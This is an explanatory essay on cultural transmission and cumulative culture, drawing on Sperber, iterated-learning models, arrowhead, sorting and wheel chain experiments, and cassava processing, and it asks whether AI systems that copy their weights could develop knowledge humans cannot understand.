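# Does having to teach discoveries to other people keep human knowledge understandable, and does AI escape that constraint?

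## The argument in brief

People can build on earlier discoveries only because those discoveries pass from one person to another. Nobody can pass on everything they know, so a learner gets some explanation, a demonstration, perhaps a textbook or a few years of formal education, and has to reconstruct the rest. This limit is called the social transmission bottleneck. According to one argument about artificial intelligence, the bottleneck has had the side effect of keeping human knowledge in concepts that people can share, because anything else was lost along the way. AI systems that improve by training, and by copying what they have learned, avoid this bottleneck, so they might develop knowledge that people cannot understand.

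The cloth merchant Antoni van Leeuwenhoek discovered microorganisms in 1674, in cloudy water from a lake near Delft. He described what he saw through his microscopes in more than two hundred letters to the Royal Society of London, according to Lee and Rhyu (2026), in *Antonie van Leeuwenhoek and the dawn of microscopic observation*. His findings survived him, but parts of his way of using the microscope were lost when he died in 1723. Knowledge of how to make a simple microscope survived because Robert Hooke had explained it in his book *Micrographia*. Leeuwenhoek made his microscopes only for his own use, writes Robertson (2023), in *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek 1723–2023*, and he grew suspicious of visitors, possibly because one of them had claimed a discovery of his. Three hundred years after Leeuwenhoek's death, Robertson is still putting modern cameras behind replicas of his instruments to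 work out how he could have got his results. One suggestion, that he polished silver plates to throw light onto the specimen, does not work.

Kayak-making is a skill that the Inughuit of far northwest Greenland lost and then relearned from other people. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) traces the Inughuit to the Thule Culture, whose people brought kayaks to the region in the Middle Ages. The craft later lapsed, and the Inughuit had no kayaks, bows or fish spears until migrants from Baffin Island, in Canada, taught them. *Living in an oasis* dates the arrival of Qillarsuaq, the best known of these migrants, to the early 1860s. He decided to leave about six years later, which was long enough to bring the skills back.

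Anthropologists and biologists study such gains and losses as cumulative culture, meaning knowledge that grows because each generation adds to what it learned from the last. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, reduce competing definitions to four core conditions: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, performance improves, and the cycle repeats. Many researchers call the result a ratchet, since faithful learning stops the group from slipping back. Over generations, a population of ordinary people can arrive at things no single genius could invent. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* points out that even paper clips and dinner forks went through a succession of inferior versions.

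The four core conditions do not require language, or even people. Gruber, Chimento and colleagues (2021), in *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species*, cite homing pigeons whose routes became straighter as experimenters replaced experienced birds with new ones. They borrow the idea of a bottleneck from research on how languages evolve, and argue that it puts pressure on any socially learned behaviour to become easier to learn. They also hold that complex traditions need learnable parts to grow from. On that view, the pressure that simplifies a technique also leaves the next learner with something to add to.

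### Five premises and a separate claim

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A discovery lasts only if someone other than the discoverer learns it.
2. Learners drop or reshape what they cannot grasp.
3. So the knowledge that survives lies in concepts that people can acquire.
4. An AI system that trains and copies its own weights needs no human learner.
5. So what it knows may leave human concepts behind.

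The five premises are easily confused with a further claim, that people's understanding kept up with their discoveries because they had to teach them. One can accept all five and still reject this causal claim. Human discoverers have human minds, so their ideas might have stayed understandable to other people even if nobody had ever needed to learn them.

The fourth premise depends on how neural networks learn and how they store what they have learned. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them. Training adjusts these numbers little by little until the network does better at its task. The trained weights are a computer file, and anyone who copies it has a second system with everything the original had learned. Unlike a human apprentice learning from a master, the copy needs no teaching and loses none of the knowledge.

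Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for the result it reaches, not for how it reasons. The model attempts a problem many times, and a program scores each result, for example by checking whether code passes its tests or a final answer matches the correct one. Training then shifts the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Reasoning that no person could follow earns the same score as clear reasoning if both reach the right answer.

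Together, these allow an AI system to discover something and retain it without any person learning it. But what the system has learned can be copied exactly only to a network of the same design. A successor with a different design has to learn again from data, some of which the older model may have written. People also still choose many of the tasks and write much of the scoring. AI self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research or generate the training that makes later AI systems more capable, would leave less of that work to people.

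The word "may" in the conclusion also matters, because removing the need for a human learner removes a pressure towards human concepts but doesn't push a system away from them. Training on a great deal of human writing, or being used to answer people's questions, could still keep a system's concepts close to human ones, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### Where the parts come from

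The list above combines ideas from writers working on culture, video games and science fiction. They did not combine these ideas themselves.

The idea that learners filter what reaches them owes most to the French anthropologist Dan Sperber, who presented it in a 1984 lecture and published it the next year. He proposed studying ideas roughly as epidemiologists study diseases, by asking which ones spread through a population and why. *The Epidemiology of Religious Representations*, a textbook supplement on his work, quotes his law that every widespread idea in an oral tradition is easy to remember, because people forget hard ideas or turn them into easier ones before they can spread. The supplement adds that writing relaxes this constraint but does not remove it, because readers' memory and attention have not changed.

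Sperber (2005) argues in *An Epidemiology of Representations* that people change ideas, rather than just losing them, because communication is "not a xerox machine". Listeners treat a speaker's words as evidence of a thought and build their own thought from that evidence. Imitation works the same way. Someone who watches a cook make a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé, not to copy every gesture and flaw. On this account, alteration is part of how learning is supposed to work.

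That leaves a puzzle about how anything stays the same. Psychologists have known since Frederic Bartlett's experiments in the early twentieth century that material passed along a chain of people distorts and decays quickly, as Sperber and Hirschfeld (2004), in *The cognitive foundations of cultural stability and diversity*, remind their readers, and yet cultures are full of stable content. Their explanation is that evolved dispositions of the mind pull different people's reconstructions towards similar results. Human beings are quick to see faces, for instance, and masks, portraits and caricatures all exploit this. The general term for such a destination is an attractor: a region in the space of possible ideas towards which people's alterations tend to drift, and near which the alterations are small and cancel out. (A body of experiments and mathematics makes the drift precise.)

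This is good support for the premise that learners reshape what they receive, but it doesn't fit the argument perfectly, because the law of 1985 concerns what people can *remember* and the premise concerns what they can *grasp*. A nonsense rhyme is easy to remember even though there is nothing in it to grasp, while a difficult theorem has much to grasp but is hard to remember, and survives in print. The attractors also aren't fixed. According to Sperber (1996), in *Author's presentation of Explaining Culture*, some are the same everywhere, while others belong to one culture and are precarious. The range of concepts that people can acquire therefore changes, partly through schooling, and an AI discovery outside today's concepts could be within those of a later generation.

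Tessler, Madeano and colleagues (2021) draw the contrast between human and machine learning most directly in *Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations*. They observe that powerful AI systems, such as the programs that mastered Go, often develop their expertise in isolation and in ways that even their designers cannot understand. They warn that AI that learns this way will be hard to understand and control. AI that joins the human community of knowledge could instead speed up the growth of knowledge across generations that made our species successful, but it would have to describe what it has learned in a way that people can understand and build on.

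In their own experiment, eighty people, in ten chains of eight, each played ten unfamiliar video games with two lives per game. After each game, the player edited a message for the next person in the chain, who read it before starting. The first players won almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation won about one and a half more on average. The typical message grew from two sentences to six. New remarks about how the objects in a game behaved became rarer along the chain, while advice on general strategy tended to become more common.

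Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with a separate group who played alone with unlimited lives. In most of the games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average solo player, after roughly the same number of lives. Each chain had to pass on its knowledge seven times, in a few sentences each time, but this seems to have hindered the players very little.

That result supports only a limited conclusion. The message box already contained the previous player's text, so a player who failed could still pass on good advice unchanged, and several chains recovered from a collapse this way. The games were also made of keys, monsters and blocks to push, which people have words for. The messages could not supply skill at the keyboard, and Tessler and colleagues suspect that this is why results varied so much between players. The experiment shows that language can carry a growing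 body of knowledge when that knowledge is easy to put into words, but it does not test what happens to discoveries that are hard to describe.

Their remarks about AI come closest to the argument as a whole, but they treat isolation as a design choice rather than a consequence of copyable weights. Their contrast fit the game-playing programs of its day reasonably well, but large language models fall partly on each side because they first learn from an enormous amount of human writing and may then train on outcomes alone.

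Science fiction reached this conclusion much earlier. In June 2000, *Nature* published Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table" (Chiang, 2000). He retitled it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection (Black Gate, *Birthday Reviews*). The story is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. "Metahumans", people with enhanced brains, do all the new science and share it directly between brains by "digital neural transfer". Ordinary journals get second-hand accounts in human language, which baffle even the most brilliant human readers.

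The story adds to the premises an account of how the gap widens. Without the neural transfer, humans cannot fully grasp the earlier findings or use the tools that new research requires, while the metahumans keep improving the transfer and come to rely on it more. Human scientists turn to interpreting metahuman work. They decipher translated papers, take metahuman devices apart to find the principles, and monitor a metahuman particle collider from a distance. They have some success. Experiments confirm one group's reading of some genetics papers, though the papers are ten years old by then. The story is not evidence about AI, and the metahumans are altered people, not machines. But Chiang saw that humans could still have some access to new knowledge after its discoverers stopped teaching it to them. In his story, people still get the benefits of the discoveries, and explanations arrive late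 and in pieces.

### Copyable, checkable, understood

People can "follow" a piece of knowledge in at least three senses, and a long division such as 3,116 ÷ 19 = 164 shows how they differ.

A technique is *copyable* if a person can reproduce it, whether or not anyone knows why it works. Most schoolchildren can copy long division by dividing, multiplying, subtracting, bringing down the next digit and repeating. A result is *checkable* if a person or a trusted program can confirm that it is correct. For example, a person can check that 3,116 divided by 19 is 164 by multiplying 164 by 19. A result is *understood* if a trained person can explain why it holds and use the idea on new problems. Someone who understands long division can explain why bringing down the next digit is legitimate, and can adapt the procedure to algebraic expressions. "Legible" is a loose term for any of the three.

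People can easily use or check something without understanding it. Many adults can carry out the steps of a procedure but have never known the reason for them. Anyone who can multiply can check a pocket calculator's answer without knowing how the calculator produced it. The researchers in Chiang's story own a working portable neutrino detector but still don't understand how it works.

Much of the dispute depends on which of the three a person means. A technique can outlive its inventor if others can copy it. The third premise, though, is about concepts, and most readers will take it as a claim about understanding. If copying is enough for survival, human culture may already contain a good deal that nobody understands, and the contrast with AI becomes less clear. The conclusion about AI is ambiguous in the same way. Suppose a system produces a proof that a computer confirms line by line but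 no mathematician can explain. One person will say that mathematics has left human reach, meaning that nobody understands the proof. Another, who may agree on all the facts, will deny it because anyone can have the proof checked.

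## How passing on a design pulls it toward the intuitive

Sperber's claim that learners reshape what they receive is hard to test on myths or recipes, because nobody knows in advance which version people would favour. Psychologists instead use transmission chains, experiments in which each participant learns from the output of the one before. If they also measure what people expect before seeing anything, they can check whether the material drifts toward those expectations. Thompson and Griffiths (2021) did this in *Human biases limit cumulative innovation*, with 1,250 people and a task that had a best answer. The designs settled partway between the best answer and the one people found natural.

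What a learner finds likely or natural before seeing any evidence is the learner's prior. Researchers also call it an inductive bias.

### Chains with no feedback

The mathematics behind the experiment comes from work on language. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what happens to a language when each speaker learns it from the previous speaker's sentences. Each learner starts with a prior probability for every possible language and uses Bayes' rule to adjust those probabilities according to how well each language accounts for the sentences heard. The learner then picks a language at random according to the adjusted probabilities and speaks it to the next person.

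After enough learners in a chain like this, the chance that someone speaks a given language equals the prior probability of that language. This holds whatever language the first person spoke and however many sentences each learner heard, as long as the chain can eventually get from any language to any other.

Suppose there are two ways to tie a knot, A and B, and learners start with a prior of 80% for A and 20% for B. Each learner sees one demonstration, which looks like the method the teacher used 90% of the time and like the other method 10% of the time. A learner who sees what looks like B will still choose A 31% of the time, because A seemed more likely to begin with. A pupil whose teacher uses B switches to A about 37% of the time, while a pupil whose teacher uses A switches to B only about 9% of the time. The switches in each direction balance when A is four times as common as B, the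 same ratio as in the prior.

If the demonstrations are clearer and mislead only 1% of the time, the switching rates fall to about 4.8% and 1.2%. The ratio is still four to one, so the chain ends up in the same place, but more slowly. If everyone started with B, the gap between B's share and its long-run share would take about eleven generations to halve, instead of one.

The general proof takes one line. Write h for the previous learner's language, d for the data that learner produces and h′ for the next learner's language. If h already follows the prior, then

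Σ_d P(h′|d) Σ_h P(d|h)P(h) = Σ_d P(h′|d)P(d) = P(h′),

so h′ follows the prior as well. The prior is the one distribution that learning leaves alone. Griffiths and Kalish also give an intuitive explanation: the first learner's data are a single piece of information, while the prior acts again on every learner in the chain.

They suggest thinking of a prior as the amount of evidence someone would need before adopting an idea. It includes the limits of working memory and whatever the learner has picked up elsewhere, so it need not be inborn. A learner never adopts an idea with a prior probability of zero, whatever the evidence. The proof doesn't require the learners to be human, so a chain of language models that learned this way would drift towards the models' priors instead of ours.

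The result depends on learners choosing at random in proportion to the probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish defend this assumption by citing many experiments in which people's choices match probabilities. If learners always take the most probable option, the quality of the data affects the outcome again. In the knot example, when demonstrations mislead 10% of the time, everyone ties the knot they seem to have seen, and A and B become equally common. At 25%, A remains more probable even after a demonstration that looks like B, so everyone ties A, and B disappears in one generation.

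The two researchers and a colleague tested the idea on 288 psychology students in Louisiana, arranged in 32 chains of nine. Each student saw horizontal bars of different lengths and learned how tall a vertical bar should be to match each one. The first student in each chain trained on a simple rule (longer means taller, or longer means shorter), a U-shaped rule or random pairs. Each later student trained only on the previous student's answers in a final test, so they couldn't use the original examples to correct any drift. In 28 of the chains, the students ended up with "longer means taller", whatever the first one had learned. Three chains settled on the opposite rule and one never settled.

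### Adding a best answer

Toolmakers get feedback on their designs, because a bad arrowhead misses its target. Thompson and Griffiths therefore built a model in which each generation copies the previous generation's designs imperfectly but also improves them.

The model represents a design as a number, θ, such as the width of an arrowhead in pixels. The best width is θ*, and the mean of the prior, μ, is the width people would tend to draw if nobody had shown them anything.

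Take copying first. A learner gets a glimpse of the inherited design, blurred by noise of variance σ². The learner also expects designs to lie near μ, give or take a spread of variance δ². Bayes' rule combines the two into a weighted average, and the weight on μ is

λ = σ² / (σ² + δ²).

A poor view or a strong expectation makes λ larger. On average, copying moves the design by λ(μ − θ), a fixed fraction of the way back to the intuitive width.

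Innovation pulls towards the best width. Thompson and Griffiths assume that people try nearby variations and take a step uphill, with a longer step where the slope is steeper. If the score falls away from its peak as ½k(θ − θ*)², where k is the steepness, the slope at θ is k(θ* − θ). A learner with innovation rate α then moves the design by αk(θ* − θ). Adding both moves to the inherited design gives the next one:

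next θ = θ + αk(θ* − θ) + λ(μ − θ) + random noise.

The chain stops drifting when the two moves cancel, that is, when αk(θ* − θ) = λ(θ − μ). Solving for θ gives

resting point = μ + β(θ* − μ), where β = αk / (αk + λ).

In the paper's Methods section, β = αas / (αas + σ²), where a is the steepness and s = σ² + δ². Dividing top and bottom by s gives the same expression.

Suppose the intuitive width is 103 pixels and the best is 75, which are close to the values in one of the experiment's conditions. The other numbers are invented: αk = 0.2, σ² = 0.25 and δ² = 1. Then λ = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2 and β = 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, so the chain settles halfway between the two widths, at 89 pixels. A chain that starts at 103 moves on average to 97.4, then 94.0, then 92.0, and gradually approaches 89. At 89, innovation reduces the width by 2.8 pixels in each generation and faulty copying adds 2.8 back.

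The chain falls short of 75 only when copying is noisy and people have a bias about width. If copying is noiseless, σ² = 0, so λ = 0 and β = 1, and the chain goes all the way to 75, coming within about three pixels after ten generations. If copying is noisy but people have no preference about width, their errors scatter in both directions and the chain still reaches 75 on average. With no innovation, β = 0 and the chain settles at μ, much as chains without feedback do.

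Copying a file of neural-network weights brings σ² about as close to 0 as possible, and this is the model's clearest support for the argument about AI. But the model also favors that argument by assuming that innovators have no bias of their own. They follow the true slope of the score, and the prior acts only when they copy.

### The arrowhead experiment

Thompson and Griffiths recruited people online in the United States to design arrowheads for a virtual hunt. Two sliders set the base width and overall length, each from 50 to 150 pixels. A better arrowhead earned more calories, up to 1,000. Each participant saw the previous person's arrowhead for three seconds and redrew it from memory. They then tested four variations, all within 30 pixels of the redrawn one on each slider, and saw a score after every test. Their final design earned them a small bonus and went to the next participant.

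The four environments differed only in which arrowhead was best. Each had 25 chains of ten people, for a total of 1,000 participants. The other 250, also in 25 chains of ten, redrew the arrowhead they had seen, without hunting or scores. If Griffiths and Kalish are right, designs in chains like these should drift to the prior, so the average of the 250 drawings gives an estimate of μ. That average was 103.2 pixels wide and 107.5 pixels long.

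| Best arrowhead (width × length, pixels) | Distance from the intuitive width | Distance from the intuitive length | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 × 75 | 28.2 | 32.5 | 856 | 151 |
| 115 × 75 | 11.8 | 32.5 | 883 | 111 |
| 75 × 115 | 28.2 | 7.5 | 934 | 78 |
| 115 × 115 | 11.8 | 7.5 | 950 | 66 |

Scores rose as the best arrowhead got closer to the intuitive one, as the model predicts. Every pair of environments differed by a statistically significant amount except the two with scores of 856 and 883. So a less intuitive width reliably lowered scores when the best arrowhead was long, but not when it was short.

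The designs moved about a third of the way from the intuitive arrowhead to the best one (an estimated 0.33 for width and 0.34 for length). By the formula for β, copying pulled about twice as hard as innovation. Where the best arrowhead was 75 by 75, these estimates put the typical design at roughly 92 by 96. After the third generation, Thompson and Griffiths found no further trend in the scores or in either dimension.

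People did learn from the hunt, as their arrowheads outscored those of the people who only redrew in all four environments. The prior also helped in every environment except 75 by 75, in that the redrawn arrowheads would have outscored randomly chosen ones. In a simulation, unbiased innovators tried four random designs near the one they inherited and passed on the best. Their designs moved toward the optimum in every environment.

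The experiment doesn't show what happens when copying is perfect, though, because Thompson and Griffiths had no group of people who inherited the exact design without having to redraw it. Such a group might have reached 75 by 75, or its members might have kept testing arrowheads that looked right to them and stopped short of it. A person who starts at the intuitive width of 103 can test a width of 75 straight away, since it is within 30 pixels, but with only four tests they may never try it. If the bias affects how people search as well as how they copy, perfect copying would remove only part of its effect.

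There are smaller problems too. The intuitive arrowhead is only a few pixels from the middle of both sliders, 100 by 100. It is reliably wider and longer than that, so people weren't choosing at random, but much of the "bias" may be the ordinary tendency of remembered sizes to shift towards the middle of a range. The regression explains 97% of the variance, but one of its two predictors, the prior mean, is the same number for everybody, so the 97% probably reflects little more than the fact that most arrowheads were around 100 pixels across. The main significance tests also treat participants in the same chain as independent, although each began with the previous one's design. The overall pattern is strong enough that it would probably survive a stricter test. Incentives were also weak. At ten cents per 200 calories, the gap between the best and worst environments was worth about five cents.

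### Choosing whom to learn from

Each person in an arrowhead chain had only one teacher, good or bad. Outside the laboratory, people can often choose whom they learn from, which can prevent a method that is hard to pass on from being lost.

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) gave 3,450 people a sorting puzzle. Participants had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time, and a pair in the wrong order swapped places. They earned more for using fewer comparisons. The 20 populations each had 12 generations of 15 people and were arranged in pairs that shared a first generation. From the second generation on, learners could see their possible teachers' scores in only one population of each pair.

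Participants rediscovered several methods known to computer scientists, and two of these methods became common. Selection sort compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each of the later ones, and so on. It always takes the same 15 comparisons and always works. Gnome sort moves an image back along the row, one neighbour at a time, until a comparison produces no swap, and then returns to where that sweep began. It can finish in as few as five comparisons, but each step depends on the result of the last comparison, so people found it harder to describe, learn and use. Of the 150 people in the first generation, who worked alone, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort.

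When learners couldn't see scores, selection sort, the easy method, dominated nine of ten populations by the last four generations. When they could see scores, gnome sort dominated eight of ten, and more than half of the participants were using it by the end, even though 65% of the people who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. At that rate, a high performer needs about three pupils to produce one successor. Visible scores help because they lead more learners to choose high performers.

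The third premise of the argument is therefore too strong as a general law. A method that is hard to describe and hard to learn can still take over a population. People passed on the complex methods mostly through demonstrations, and written descriptions added less. Gnome sort survived as a technique people could copy, but the experiment doesn't establish how many of the people who used it understood why it puts the images in order.

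Copying can rescue a better method only if somebody discovers it first and learners can tell who is doing well. A score on a screen makes success easy to see, but a farmer may wait years to find out whether a neighbour's method was better or the neighbour was lucky. Learners also have to be willing to copy, and in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, people seem to have copied an algorithm's solutions less often than comparable human ones.

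### How much has to get through

In the arrowhead model, slightly better copying gives a slightly better design. Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025) found a more abrupt effect in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* when they limited how much information one simulated learner could send to the next.

In Prystawski and colleagues' model, learners try to work out the probabilities of three outcomes, which are really 70%, 20% and 10%. Each learner sees one outcome, updates their belief and passes it on. A belief consists of three counts, roughly how often the learner thinks each outcome has come up. The channel to the next learner carries a limited number of bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. There are a little over 9,000 possible beliefs, so sending one perfectly would take about 13 bits. For each limit, the researchers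 calculated the channel that loses the least useful information.

With less than about six or seven bits, learners in the twentieth generation did worse than someone who had learned alone. Between about 7.5 and 10 bits, accuracy often dipped at first, then recovered and levelled off. Above 10 bits, it was almost as good as with perfect communication. The thresholds depend on the task, but several versions of the model produce a similarly shaped curve. Where the curve is steep, a fraction of a bit can determine whether knowledge keeps accumulating or gets stuck.

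Very poor communication does harm because it replaces the lost information with a belief that can mislead. At zero bits, the best the channel can do is give nearly everyone the counts (4, 4, 4), which represent a fairly confident belief that the three outcomes are equally likely. The next learner has to unlearn this belief, unlike someone starting from scratch. When Prystawski and colleagues changed the true probabilities to 50%, 25% and 25%, which are closer to equal, even low-capacity chains beat solitary learners. At 90%, 5% and 5%, the damage was much worse. The arrowhead scores follow the same pattern, as people did best when the answer was close to what they would have drawn anyway.

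The plateaus have a different cause, which matters more for the question of shared concepts. In a smaller version of the task with only two counts, a medium-capacity channel delivers the belief (1, 4) intact but almost never delivers (5, 3). Prystawski and colleagues call beliefs like (5, 3) "hard to talk about". If such a belief lies on the way to a better one, each generation may reach it but fail to pass it on, so the chain cannot build on it even though individual learners can hold it.

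Strong selection for good teachers also made up for some of the lost capacity, because a teacher's success gives some information about the truth. Below about two bits of capacity, no amount of selection produced progress.

Prystawski and colleagues also prove a limit that holds beyond their simulation. Suppose a chain of learners has to identify which of N equally likely possibilities is true. The probability that it fails is at least

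1 − (I + 1) / log₂N.

Here I is the smaller of two totals, both measured in bits. The first is the information that the learners pass along, added up over the generations. The second is the information about the truth in the first learner's starting belief and everyone's observations. With 1,024 possibilities, log₂N is 10, so a chain with I = 4 must fail at least half the time. Perfect copying is therefore not enough, and an AI system that preserves everything it knows still needs new evidence to learn more. The limit is loose for long chains, because even small amounts of information add up over enough generations, whether or not they are what the learners needed.

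These are ideal Bayesian learners, not people, and Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that refining an estimate is a narrower kind of progress than building new technologies on old ones.

### What two sliders leave out

Nobody in the arrowhead experiment needed a new concept. An arrowhead of 75 by 75 may look wrong, but anyone can understand it, and two numbers describe it completely. If participants could have passed on a note reading "75, 75", the copying noise would have almost disappeared, and so would the pull that the model describes. People have long used rulers, templates and technical drawings to copy designs more accurately. An apprentice can also usually keep the old arrowhead on the bench instead of seeing it for only three seconds. In the model's terms, much of what institutions do for knowledge could be described as reducing the copying noise, σ².

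The sliders also let participants change only an arrowhead's width and length, so nobody could add a barb. Thompson and Griffiths measured a mild preference among options that everybody could already imagine. The argument about AI concerns ideas that people might be unable to form at all, which are closer to the zero-probability ideas in Griffiths and Kalish's mathematics. Enough evidence, or a steep enough score, overcomes a preference but not a prior of zero. The experiment can't show whether any true and useful idea has a prior of zero for human beings.

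Finally, the model keeps the intuitive width, μ, fixed, and Thompson and Griffiths list changing priors among the things they have not studied. But a child who grows up surrounded by narrow arrowheads will presumably come to expect narrow ones. The equation can be extended to include this by letting the intuitive width move a tenth of the way towards current practice in each generation. The worked example, which came to rest at 89, then continues to 75, halving the remaining distance about every fifteen generations. If education can shift what people find natural even a little, the bottleneck in this model only delays the counterintuitive design.

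## Techniques that people copy without understanding

The best arrowhead in a virtual hunt is best only because the researchers chose its dimensions, but real tools work for reasons that their users may not know. In 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which chains of students made a wheel roll faster without understanding any better why it did. If human technology usually develops this way, people can inherit a technique without the concepts that explain it, and the third premise is too strong.

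### A faster wheel

The wheel had four spokes, each with a small weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible arrangements. Participants chose an arrangement on a computer. An experimenter then set the weights, released the wheel at the top of a sloping track and timed it over about a metre.

A wheel with its weights close to the axle has a low moment of inertia, so it takes less effort to get spinning. A wheel whose centre of mass starts high and to one side gets a better push at the start, because the extra weight falls as the wheel begins to turn. But moving a weight outwards for a better start also makes the wheel harder to spin, so the fastest wheel is a compromise between the two.

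Derex and his colleagues recruited students in Lille, France, and arranged 70 of them in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts. Everyone after the first in a chain could see the exact arrangement and speed of the previous student's last two wheels, so nobody had to rely on memory, which is what pulled people towards intuitive arrowheads. On their final attempts, the first students averaged 123.6 metres per hour, or about 29 seconds for a metre. The fifth students averaged 145.7, or about 25 seconds. The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154, so after four handovers the chains had closed a little over 70% of the gap between the first students' average and the maximum.

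After the attempts, each student predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The wheels differed in their moment of inertia in five pairs and in their centre of mass in the other five. The first students averaged 4.6 correct answers out of ten, and the fifth students averaged 4.5.

In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a theory of up to 340 characters. These chains improved at about the same rate as the others, and the students' understanding barely changed, although the last students did slightly better on the test if they had inherited a theory. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and centre of mass. Another 32 received a theory that covered just one of these, and 18 received an irrelevant theory.

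Students who inherited only half of the theory, that the weights should be close to the axle, did better on the questions about inertia but worse on those about centre of mass. Students who inherited the other half showed the reverse pattern. This was probably because both groups built only wheels that fitted the half they had learned. Students who inherited no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels showed the same uneven understanding. An explanation can therefore limit what the next person tries, and so what they can discover.

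The students tended, however, to put the extra weight at the top and on the side that helped the wheel start, so they had useful intuitions about which changes to try. The experiment shows that a technique can improve without any growth in understanding along the chain, but not that people with no understanding could have improved it.

### Was the test fair?

When the wheel paper appeared, François Osiurak's group in Lyon was gathering evidence for the opposite view, that technology improves because people can reason about how physical objects behave. The group calls this ability technical reasoning. In its own account, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the group recalls noticing that students could answer "wheel 1", "wheel 2" or "no difference", and that "no difference" was always wrong. Anyone who assumed that the three answers were equally common would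 therefore lose about a third of the marks.

The scores make this worry plausible. Someone who chose between the two wheels by tossing a coin would average five correct answers, slightly more than Derex's students did. But a bad option lowers scores in every generation, so although it could have hidden an improvement, it isn't evidence that there was one.

So the Lyon group rebuilt the wheel and wrote two new tests of 24 questions each, without the "no difference" option. It also added a control group of people who never used the wheel. This time, both understanding and speed rose along the chains.

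*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) reports a third run of the wheel experiment, with 90 people in 18 chains in Gothenburg. The wheels got faster again. The test used Derex's ten pairs without the "no difference" option, and scores still rose only slightly. This suggests that the option wasn't the main reason for the flat scores in Lille, and that the Lyon result may owe more to its different questions.

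The Gothenburg group also graded the theories that participants wrote, from zero to four. Grades rose by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Scores on the ten pairs had no clear relation to theory grades or wheel speed. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test was flawed because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing pictures of them.

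That is a fair criticism of the test, but the theories are an imperfect measure of understanding too. Everyone after the first participant had read the previous person's theory, so a later participant could write a better one partly by copying. Speed and grades also both rose along the chains, so they would be correlated to some extent even if neither affected the other.

The replications therefore challenge only part of Derex's claim. Understanding can grow as a technique improves, and the finding that it stayed flat in Lille may depend on how the researchers measured it. Neither replication shows that the wheels improved *because* people understood them better. Better wheels could also have improved people's understanding. Högberg and colleagues note that reproducing a predecessor's wheel can itself improve a person's technical reasoning, and a fast wheel is a good example to learn from.

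Osiurak's group has since developed its view into a theory of how techniques stay stable. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* (Osiurak, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) describes technical reasoning as a way of reconstructing a technique, which lets different learners converge on the best solution. This resembles Sperber's attractors, except that the attractor is a solution that works. Derex, in *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, had already objected that an earlier statement of the theory neglects the time and energy people would need to acquire skills this way. Even a person who could work out a technique may do better to copy it.

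### Cassava

People can see within half a minute how fast a wheel rolls, but some traditional techniques protect against harm that takes years to appear, which makes the reasons for them much harder to discover.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made cassava preparation a standard example of copying without understanding, in a chapter excerpted in University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*. Cassava, or manioc, is a starchy root that grows well in poor soil, but its bitter varieties release cyanide when people eat them. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The work takes about a quarter of their day.

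Henrich asks what would happen if a mother tested which steps she could skip. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents vomiting and stomach pain, so a much shorter method would seem to work. The remaining cyanide could cause goitre, nerve damage or paralysis of the legs, but only after years of meals that tasted fine. She could not learn much from her neighbours, because they all follow the full procedure and she has probably never seen anyone with cyanide poisoning. To discover what the last steps are for, she would have to connect an unfamiliar illness with a change in cooking many years earlier. Henrich calls such steps "causally opaque", meaning that a person can't readily infer what they do or how they depend on each other.

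On his account, the tradition survives because people tend to trust what they inherit. In experiments, children and adults copy steps that do nothing to produce the reward, even when they are alone and even when the experimenters have told them to leave such steps out. So people don't always ignore irrelevant gestures the way Sperber's soufflé cook does. They seem to copy more faithfully when they can't tell which gestures are irrelevant.

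Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans need much faith. The laborious early steps remove most of the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, so their benefits are obvious. The long wait at the end takes little effort. Darna Dufour, who had measured the cyanide left after each stage, told them that the wait lets the dough ferment, giving the bread a sourdough flavour and a texture that people prefer.

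This is a good answer to the claim that people copy the last step for no reason, but it doesn't show that they understand what the step does. A cook who waits two days for better bread has a reason to wait, but she need not know that waiting also protects her family's health. Mercier and Morin also concede that the Tukanoans may like the sour taste because they grew up with it, in which case the tradition came before the preference. They suggest testing this by offering both kinds of bread to people from other cultures.

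Cases where people lack the tradition or abandon it give Henrich some support. According to the BBC's *How do people learn to cook a poisonous plant safely?*, cassava reached Africa only in the 17th century, without the South American method, and cyanide poisoning still occurs there. The comparison is imperfect because the populations and diets also differ in other ways. A reader's comment under Mercier and Morin's post quotes the physician Hans Rosling, who traced a 1981 outbreak of paralysis to unprocessed cassava. The farmers all knew that cassava needed three days of processing, but none had heard of anyone falling ill from cassava. After a terrible harvest, the government was paying record prices for processed cassava, so the farmers sold what they had, came home hungry and ate roots straight from the fields.

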